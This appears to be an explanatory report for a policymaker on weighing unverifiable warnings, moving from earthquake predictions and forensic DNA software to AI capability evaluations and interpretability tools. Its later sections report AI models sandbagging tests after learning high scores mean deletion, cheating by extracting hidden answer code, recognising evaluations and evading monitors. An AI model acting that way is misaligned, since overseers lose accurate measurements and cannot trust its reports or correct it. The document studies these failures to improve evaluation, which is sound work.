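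The council found nothing in the data or the theory to support the predicted times, places and magnitudes. It could not give Peru an all-clear, because a major earthquake was possible on any day. In effect, it gave Brady's warning a likelihood ratio of 1, so Peruvians had as much reason to worry about earthquakes as before he spoke. This was hard to convey, and the Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* concluded that the Peruvian government, which had asked for the review, could now relax.

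Many people in Lima were still afraid in June 1981, five months after the official reviewers had rejected the warning. Word had leaked in 1980 that the Peruvian Red Cross had asked the United States for 100,000 body bags. John Filson, a USGS official, flew to Lima that June to calm the public and found that property values had fallen drastically because of the warning. People who could afford to leave had gone away for the weekend of the predicted foreshock, and his hotel had only about a third of its normal bookings.

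No earthquake came on 28 June. Spence had already disavowed the prediction, and Brady, who had moved the date to 10 July, retracted it later that month. Filson had feared that if Brady kept changing the date, he would "eventually get a hit" and many people would then accept his theories. A magnitude 8.0 earthquake struck the coast south of Lima in 2007, so a vague enough version of the prediction would have come true.

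The predicted earthquake did not happen in the summer of 1981, but that is only weak evidence that the council judged well. Enormous earthquakes are so rare that a panel could dismiss almost any dated prediction of one and be right. The contradiction the council exposed is a better reason to trust its judgement.

### Warning and reassurance at L'Aquila

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, issued a series of earthquake predictions, while government officials and scientists tried to calm the public. Residents could not check either the predictions or the reassurances.

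Giuliani's predictions had no official backing. Residents learned from the media that he was measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, but they had no tested record to judge his method by. They could not easily assess the officials' reasoning either, because it depended on specialist knowledge of how often a series of small earthquakes leads to a large one.

The Italian government later asked the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a group of earth scientists, to review the evidence. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the commission found that none of the proposed warning signs it examined, including radon and unusual animal behaviour, had led to a successful method of short-term prediction. At least two of Giuliani's predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. There were still good reasons for concern, because a 2004 hazard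 map had shown the area to be one of the most dangerous in Italy, and earthquakes tend to cluster, so a series of small ones slightly raises the chance of a large one.

Officials defensibly said that nobody had a validated method of predicting earthquakes, that such swarms were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. But on 31 March, shortly before a meeting of the government's expert committee on major risks, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. He had presented a small probability as no danger at all, and the evidence did not support his explanation.

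At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people and drove over 65,000 from their homes. The commission found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They argued that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and that false reassurance had persuaded some residents to stay indoors that night, although local families traditionally went outside after a tremor. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015. De Bernardinis, who had told people not to worry, was the only defendant whose conviction survived, though commentators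 often described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

The commission advised governments to use forecasts instead of predictions. It defined a prediction as a statement that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place, period and range of magnitudes, and a forecast as the probability that one will. It recommended publishing these probabilities regularly and using cost-benefit analysis to decide in advance which probability should trigger which alert. It warned that when such information is missing, rumours and amateur predictions take its place. Albarello similarly argues that scientists at L'Aquila who denied that any reliable forecast was possible left the subject to unsupervised enthusiasts.

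Decisions remain difficult even with a forecast, because the probability of a large earthquake can rise many times over and still be less than 1 per cent per day. Under the action threshold formula, a one-day measure at a probability of 1 per cent is worthwhile only if, should the earthquake strike, it would avert harm worth more than 100 times its cost. Evacuating a city would rarely meet that threshold, but telling people which buildings are weak and that sleeping outside is a reasonable precaution might well do so.

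### Why a nearby hit is weak evidence

Giuliani's warning of 30 March is generally reported to have named Sulmona, a town more than 50 kilometres from L'Aquila, where the earthquake struck a week later. Even a closer match would not have shown by itself that his method worked, though many people thought the earthquake had proved him right.

Suppose a forecaster with no skill issues three warnings at random during a 14-week earthquake swarm, each covering a different week, and one damaging earthquake strikes in that time. The chance that a warning covers the week of the earthquake is 3 in 14, or 21 per cent. If the forecaster's supporters also accept an earthquake in the week after a warning expires, the chance can reach 6 in 14, or 43 per cent. Accepting earthquakes in nearby towns raises the chance again, because doubling the distance that counts as a hit quadruples the area.

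Suppose an official initially thinks the forecaster's method has a 1 per cent chance of working, and that a working method would be certain to score a hit under these generous rules. One hit has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.43, or about 2.3, so it raises the probability that the method works from 1 per cent to only 2.3 per cent. The false alarms should then lower that probability.

A forecaster with a radon detector who warns of a large earthquake whenever there are many small ones will also be right more often than chance, even if the detector adds nothing. A fair test must therefore compare the method with forecasts based on the small earthquakes alone. The commission recommended a similar comparison for every forecasting model, using earthquakes that had not yet happened, so that nobody could adjust the rules afterwards.

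One successful warning can be misleading, as two earthquakes in China showed. Officials evacuated much of the city of Haicheng before a large earthquake in February 1975, partly because of a burst of smaller ones. They gave no warning before the earthquake that destroyed Tangshan in July 1976 and killed about 240,000 people.

An AI laboratory could benefit from the same generous scoring. It might predict that a model will shut down a power grid, then claim to have been right when criminals use the model to steal passwords. The minister should score the laboratory's original prediction and also count forgotten predictions.

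### Courts and secret forensic software

Judges often have to assess experts whose work they could not do themselves, and they have developed rules for doing so. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, a Scottish case of 1953, a homeowner claimed that blasting for a sewer had damaged his house. The city argued that the court had to accept its explosives expert's conclusions because no other expert had contradicted them. The court rejected this argument and held that experts must supply the scientific criteria for testing their conclusions, so that the judge or jury can reach an independent judgement. Under this rule, an AI laboratory could not win a case simply because nobody else had tested its model.

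The US Supreme Court set out a more detailed approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. It told federal judges to consider several factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how to use it
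- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The court meant these as a flexible guide. Some state courts kept an older rule, the Frye test, which asks mainly about general acceptance.

New Jersey still used the Frye test in criminal cases when the Appellate Division of its Superior Court decided *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017, two Jersey City police officers saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett and another man nearby. Some of the DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its software, TrueAllele, uses a statistical model to compare the probability that a given person contributed to a sample with the probability that an unrelated person did. The software identified Pickett as a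 source of DNA on a revolver and the mask.

Cybergenetics had published its general method but treated the source code as a trade secret. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person would need eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines of code. The company offered the defence's expert a supervised inspection. He would be allowed to take notes only by hand and would face an automatic $1 million fine if he broke the agreement. The expert objected that he also needed to run the program.

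The prosecution had some evidence that did not depend on TrueAllele. Traditional analysis had already found that Pickett was the main contributor to two other DNA samples from the mask. There was much less independent evidence that the software was reliable. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had conducted the 36 validation studies. Perlin was an author of six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals, and he had advised on the other.

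Eighteen courts had previously refused to let independent experts evaluate the code. This was weaker support for Cybergenetics than it might seem, because many later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which had accepted Perlin's own testimony and cited two studies that he had helped write. The New Jersey judges called the resulting decisions a "house of cards". The later rulings added authority but little new evidence, as happens when governments each accept a warning because others have.

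In February 2021 the judges ordered Cybergenetics to give the defence access to the code and its development records, under a protective order to keep this material from competitors. In similar cases, a defendant would first have to show a specific need for access. The judges' strongest example was FST, another DNA program, which New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. A review of its code showed that it sometimes left data out of its calculations without telling users and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Earlier validation studies had not revealed the problem.

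The judges' other main example was weaker. They wrote that analysts had found errors in a rival program, STRmix, after its maker had to reveal the code, but later in the same opinion they accepted that testing had found the errors first. The maker, STRmix (2021), also complained that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about the program.

The FST and STRmix cases therefore support auditing a method and testing its results, respectively. Testing can miss a fault that affects only certain unusual samples. Reading the code can reveal such a fault but may not show whether the statistical model suits real crime scenes. Ideally, a minister would have both done for a laboratory's hacking test, and a protective order is one way to allow this without publishing attack code.

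The ruling sent the case back to the trial court so that the defence could investigate, but did not establish that TrueAllele was unreliable. Within two weeks prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). New Jersey's Supreme Court moved its criminal courts towards the Daubert approach in 2023.

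### What the cases have in common

In every case, outsiders could run some test without fully understanding the method. Analysts could compare Curveball's story with satellite images, and the council could compare Brady's equation with his own examples. Anyone in L'Aquila could have kept a list of Giuliani's predictions. In New Jersey, a court could order the company to let an expert run its program. The outcome usually depended on whether anyone with authority insisted on the test and accepted an unwelcome result.

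Technical detail also impressed people more than it should have. Analysts trusted Curveball partly because he described equipment precisely, and Krumpe admired mathematics that specialists could not follow. A fraudulent or mistaken source can provide detail too, so the minister should ask whether any of it has produced a prediction that could have proved wrong.

The people who had to act often heard the experts' conclusions but not their doubts. Powell never heard that Curveball might be lying, and De Bernardinis told the public that a small risk was no risk. The minister can reduce this problem by speaking directly to the people who ran the tests and asking the most sceptical of them to write down their objections. This would not have helped with Brady, because he had no doubts.

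The minister cannot use these cases to estimate how often uncheckable warnings are true, because people remember them for their drama. Suppose a source gives 100 warnings, of which 40 are true. Suppose also that one in six of the false warnings becomes famous because it causes a panic or a scandal, while only one in 40 of the true ones becomes famous, because timely action usually prevents the disaster. The famous cases will then include ten false warnings and one true one, and the source will seem to be right only 9 per cent of the time, when the actual rate is 40 per cent.

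One well-known successful warning came in June 1991, when the Philippine authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people from around Mount Pinatubo on volcanologists' advice. The volcano erupted violently within days. If it had not erupted, the same advice might now be a standard example of a costly false alarm.

The same distortion affects all-clears. If one swarm in 100 ended in a destructive earthquake, officials who reassured the public every time would be right 99 times, and only the one wrong reassurance would lead to a trial. To learn a source's real error rates, the minister would need a list of all its claims over some period, compiled by someone who didn't yet know how they turned out.

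## What does a capability evaluation show, and how much of it can outsiders check?

A capability evaluation assesses whether an AI model could cause a particular harm or help someone else cause it. The testers choose a threat scenario, a capability threshold, tasks to stand in for the harmful activity, a way of getting the model to do its best, a scoring rule and a group of people to compare the model with. Changing any of these choices can turn a warning into an all-clear. Outsiders usually see the scores and the conclusion, but only some details of the choices behind them.

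### From a threat to a set of tasks

Testers first have to decide how the harm might happen. An inexperienced criminal and a foreign intelligence officer would need different kinds of help to attack a hospital network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that testers need a detailed scenario to translate test results into an assessment of risk. To simulate an inexperienced attacker, for example, they could use prompts from such attackers' recorded conversations with AI systems.

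A published report usually names the broad danger, such as cyber attacks, but leaves out the details, which may rely on sensitive information about real attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents the minister from seeing which scenarios the testers overlooked. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence that the model would do poorly in others.

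The testers then need a capability threshold, which companies tend to publish in general terms. OpenAI's high-risk threshold for biology was whether a model could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (quoted in Stein-Perlman, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, 2025). A test score doesn't measure that directly, so someone has to decide how high a score would indicate meaningful help. UK AISI aims to settle this in advance for every threshold. Otherwise a company can see the results first and then decide they were not high enough.

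Testers cannot let a model attack a working hospital, so they use stand-in tasks. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find text hidden in a target computer. Reports normally give the name of the test and the share of tasks the model solved, but they often omit the tasks themselves, partly so that future models cannot learn the answers in training. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, it built a new test from software flaws of the previous three months, in case the model had already seen older ones.

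UK AISI wants developers to promise not to log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full methods to them. If the institute sends the minister a warning, the developer may therefore be no better able to check it than the minister is.

### Getting the model to do its best

Testers can badly underestimate a model by giving it poor tools. On a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. With better software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to show that a low score proves little. Stein-Perlman describes what appears to be the same case and names Meta as the company behind the original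 tests. He adds that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta was therefore right to conclude that it didn't, but its tests were not good evidence for that conclusion.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but according to Stein-Perlman it later allowed only one attempt on such tasks. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts at a task has about a 65 per cent chance of passing under the ten-attempt rule and a 10 per cent chance under the one-attempt rule. The right number of attempts depends on the threat, because a programmer can run a model ten times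 and keep the best result, while an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get another try.

Outsiders seldom learn how hard the testers tried. Stein-Perlman found a rare case in which two teams had tested the same model on the same AI research tasks. Anthropic's team got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, got 0.51. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own tests, an improvement a tenth as large as the difference between the two teams' scores. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

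A minister who receives an all-clear can at least ask how long the testers worked and whether they had a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, which UK AISI considers essential. UK AISI's quickest tests take a few days and its most thorough ones several weeks, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Testers can also make a model look too capable if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for each purpose.

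### How one scoring rule can change the answer

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but open-ended answers require judgement. Testers often have another AI model grade these answers using a marking scheme written by specialists. UK AISI checks these automatic grades against human ones. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how often the grader was wrong, or how much the score would change if the testers ran the test again. Academic papers often omit such information too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

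In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The test uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

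| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50 hours, the same model on the same tasks would have received an all-clear under METR's usual rule and triggered a warning under either of the others.

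None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that cheating is as good as solving them. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The choice of rule also depends on the test's purpose. For example, Sol hid code in some of its submissions to reveal how METR would test them, which a security specialist might count as a small success at hacking even though it is a failure at programming.

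METR published all three estimates and warned that none was robust. An evaluator that published only the first could have misled its readers without stating anything false. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

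### Comparing the model with people

A model's score of 60 per cent on a test might be alarming if experts score 40 and unremarkable if beginners score 90. Testers have to decide how skilled the people in the comparison should be, how long they get, whether they can use the internet and whether they are paid to do well. A model that outperforms bored volunteers may still be much less capable than a motivated attacker. If a report gives only an average score for "experts", readers cannot tell whether the model was compared with bored volunteers or with people as motivated as an attacker.

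The most informative comparison is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI model and others use existing tools such as a search engine. This shows roughly how much danger the model would add, which is what the minister wants to know. But uplift studies are slow, and the tasks must not be harmful themselves, so testers cannot run one for every danger. They mostly rely on quicker tests, and UK AISI considers it an open question how well quick tests predict the results of thorough ones.

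### Why a success is easier to check than a failure

A successful test often produces something an outsider can examine. If a model writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), a specialist can run it on a copy of the software to see whether it works. The specialist doesn't need to know what prompts the testers used or how the model found the flaw. A failed test leaves only a record of the model's attempts, and a better prompt might have improved those attempts.

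Some successes are harder to check. If a model gives instructions for making a dangerous virus, nobody can responsibly follow them to find out whether they work, so expert graders have to judge them by reading them. A warning about biology may therefore depend much more on trust in the graders than a warning about hacking does.

Even a genuine success on a test may not carry over to real attacks. A model that correctly answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard hacking test will probably do about as well on other questions of the same kind, but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real attacks don't come from a standard set. A test can also understate what a model can do, because the model may find methods in the real world that the test did not allow.

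A stand-in task can support a warning if success at it is enough to show that the model could do the dangerous thing, but it can support an all-clear only if the model could not do the dangerous thing without being able to do the task. Suppose a test requires the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, and the model fails. An attacker might still get in by using the model to write an email that persuades a nurse to reveal a password. The all-clear would then be wrong even if the testers had got the best possible performance out of the model.

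Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind any all-clear for an existing model:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the stand-in tasks could not do the dangerous ones.
- The testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

They think companies might be able to justify these assumptions for deliberate misuse, because the testers need only be better than the attackers at using the model. The testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. The testers lose those advantages if the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. And a foreign intelligence service might be better at this work than the testers.

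The assumptions are much harder to justify for an AI system that might cause harm on its own. Testers would need to find the limit of what the system can do, not just what a person could get out of it, and nobody knows how to tell when that limit has been reached. Training the model further on human examples may reveal an ability, but there are no such examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Judging a future model safe requires more assumptions, including that a milder warning sign will appear well before the danger does.

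In the earlier example, an all-clear from a decent test reduced the probability of danger from 10 per cent to just under 3. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failed tests do not provide strong evidence that an ability is absent, which is too sweeping if it means that the minister can learn very little from them. But a company could not honestly report the remaining probability as zero, and it would be much higher if the testers had barely tried.

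They propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review them. This would take little effort, and the minister could see where an all-clear was weakest. They also want regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate, which is far more drastic. By their own account, nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous systems, so strict enforcement would stop work on any model powerful enough for those assumptions to matter.

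### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Elicitation becomes harder still if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that they would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar experiments in which models scored lower after learning that high scores would restrict their release. Because the researchers gave the models a reason to do badly, these experiments show that models can sandbag but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

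In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of such covert behaviour. They trained two models to avoid actions such as lying and secretly failing tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But both models became more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added or removed such remarks. OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness may have distorted the results, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

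Researchers have since measured evaluation awareness in several ways. The simplest is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they studied. These figures indicate how well models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

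Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss most of the cases in which it recognises a test. O'Brien reports that in trials by UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but brought up the testing unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor was slightly worse at identifying tests (72 per cent) but mentioned them much more often (11 per cent). Counting only the mentions would have made the problem appear to be shrinking.

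More recent figures are generally higher. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, according to Forkast. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that test awareness appeared to influence a real choice in 43 per cent of its automated behaviour audits, up from 36 per cent or less for three earlier models. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. These measurements use different methods, so they do not form a single trend line.

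It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but that the effects on its behaviour were so far modest. A small outside experiment five months later found a larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

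Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often misread the test's purpose. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test matched real use only approximately, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model which spots a test will always try to look safe.

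For dangerous capabilities, though, a model's awareness of being tested makes all-clears less reliable, while affecting warnings less. A model that recognises a hacking test can hide its skill, but it cannot write a working exploit without that skill. In the earlier example of 100 models, the test flagged 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and cleared the other 2. If half of those 8 recognise the test and fail on purpose, the test clears 6 dangerous models instead of 2, and the probability that a cleared model is dangerous rises from just under 3 per cent to nearly 8 per cent.

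The same change lowers the probability that a flagged model is dangerous from 31 to 18 per cent, because there are still 18 false alarms but fewer true ones. But specialists can remove most false alarms by checking whether each exploit works. If only one false alarm remains, a warning is right 8 times out of 9 when no model sandbags, and 4 times out of 5 when half of the detectable dangerous models do. Specialists cannot check all-clears this way.

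Monitoring may not catch the deception either. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. For similar reasons, METR found it partly reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since the models might only have learned to hide it. An evaluation can also end without a verdict. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its first tests of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

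### Do company reports support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman mainly objects to the last stage, in which a company turns scores into a verdict. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that its o3 model had not reached the high-risk threshold for biology. Yet the model had matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of the four tests in its report, and the fourth was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI did not explain how these results fit its conclusion. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human performance.

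He found the same gap in reports on hacking. OpenAI stated that its models could not solve professional-level challenges often enough to be dangerous, but one of its systems solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI did not specify what success rate would be dangerous. For one group of three tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, which had already passed two of them.

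One reader replied that companies may be right to set very high thresholds, because tests rarely require the long memory and continuous learning that real work requires. That could well be true, and it would explain why a model can beat experts on a test without being able to replace them. Even so, the companies should make this argument themselves and state what result would change their minds. Stein-Perlman criticizes them for not supporting their conclusions and does not claim that the conclusions are wrong.

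The system cards of 2026 address part of the criticism. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use the model on difficult biology projects. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one project, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. These results are much more informative than a multiple-choice score, although graders and participants were estimating what would have happened without the model.

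The card still did not make clear what result would have crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold. Thezvi agreed with the company's decision not to declare the threshold crossed, but described such judgements as "a function of vibes". He rejected the company's conclusion about automated AI research, because METR had estimated days earlier that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. Readers who cannot see the rule connecting scores to verdicts can reasonably accept one verdict and reject another from the same document.

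Companies also judge a new model by comparing it with an old one. Anthropic prepared no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 because it judged the model no more advanced than one it had already assessed. This saves work and is sensible if the earlier assessment was sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new model. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a company could also pass a dangerous level without any single comparison looking alarming.

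Some of the newer cards are clearer about what a clean result can prove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Disclosure of evaluation awareness has improved less. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness in Mythos 5.2, but objects that its card gives little or no indication of how far, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour. A reader who learns that evaluation awareness occurs in 43 per cent of audits still doesn't know how much less to trust the results.

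A UK AISI practice would address much of Stein-Perlman's complaint. Before it gets access to a model, UK AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and the kinds of claim it expects to make, and has reviewers approve them. A laboratory could do the same and add the scores that would lead it to give a warning. The laboratory could then show the minister that document, dated before the tests began, without revealing any of the test tasks.

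## What can interpretability tools add to the evidence?

A model that recognises a test can adjust its answers, so testers would like evidence that does not depend on those answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares trying to detect deceit from a model's behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. An investigator may learn something from the reply but cannot rely on it. Amodei would like to examine the model with something more like a brain scan.

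Such a scan uses the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a text. Researchers can turn these numbers into a statement that a minister could understand in several ways, and each method can fail differently.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in a model's activations. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight to each number so that the total is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent:

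score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. A score above a chosen cut-off counts as a detection. Finally, the researchers test the probe on examples they did not use to fit it, preferably of a different kind.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a fairly small model. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some containing "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They then tested them on 3,850 examples from other collections, including new jailbreaks and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous sentence in capitals. The probes were nearly perfect even on these new examples.

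A minister might hear that, according to a probe, the model internally recognised a test in 6 per cent of trials. That claim could be false if the probe had learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept of being tested. In the DeepMind team's original data, the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team had to remove these differences. A probe may also detect information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

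The labels used to train probes are another weakness. People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful, but nobody has a large collection of confirmed cases in which a model was secretly plotting. Researchers have to stage such cases, so a probe trained on them may detect signs of the staging instead of the plotting.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. They could search more widely if each neuron stood for one concept, but Amodei explains that most respond to a jumble of unrelated ones, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to separate them. It rebuilds each set of activations from a few patterns in a very large dictionary:

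activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. A person or another AI model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest, then names the feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

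The minister might hear that a feature for deception was active while the model answered. This would be misleading if the feature was mislabeled or also responded to stories about deception. A report that no such feature was active is even weaker evidence, since the tool's dictionary of features may not contain one for deception.

The DeepMind team tested whether probes that used only a few autoencoder features detected harmful requests better than ordinary probes. They performed worse on new data. If the autoencoder had captured the model's real concepts, they should have performed better, because they would not have relied on accidental clues such as brackets. A probe using a single feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new datasets, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only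 about half the gap. The autoencoder also seems to have discarded relevant information, because ordinary probes did worse when given only its reconstruction of the activations.

Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and other disappointing results. They still found the features useful for exploration, and had used them to discover the problem with brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods gave similar results even on tasks of that kind. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers repeatedly thought sparse autoencoders had an advantage, which disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple method.

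Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. The rate for real models may be different, but suppose an autoencoder had a 9 per cent chance of finding the feature that would expose a hidden aim, and never raised a false alarm. Finding nothing would then lower a 10 per cent probability of a hidden aim to 9.2 per cent.

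### Changing the activity and watching the behaviour

Researchers can also strengthen or remove a pattern of activity while the model is running and compare its behaviour with an unaltered run. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such an intervention can show that the activity affects what the model does, which a probe cannot.

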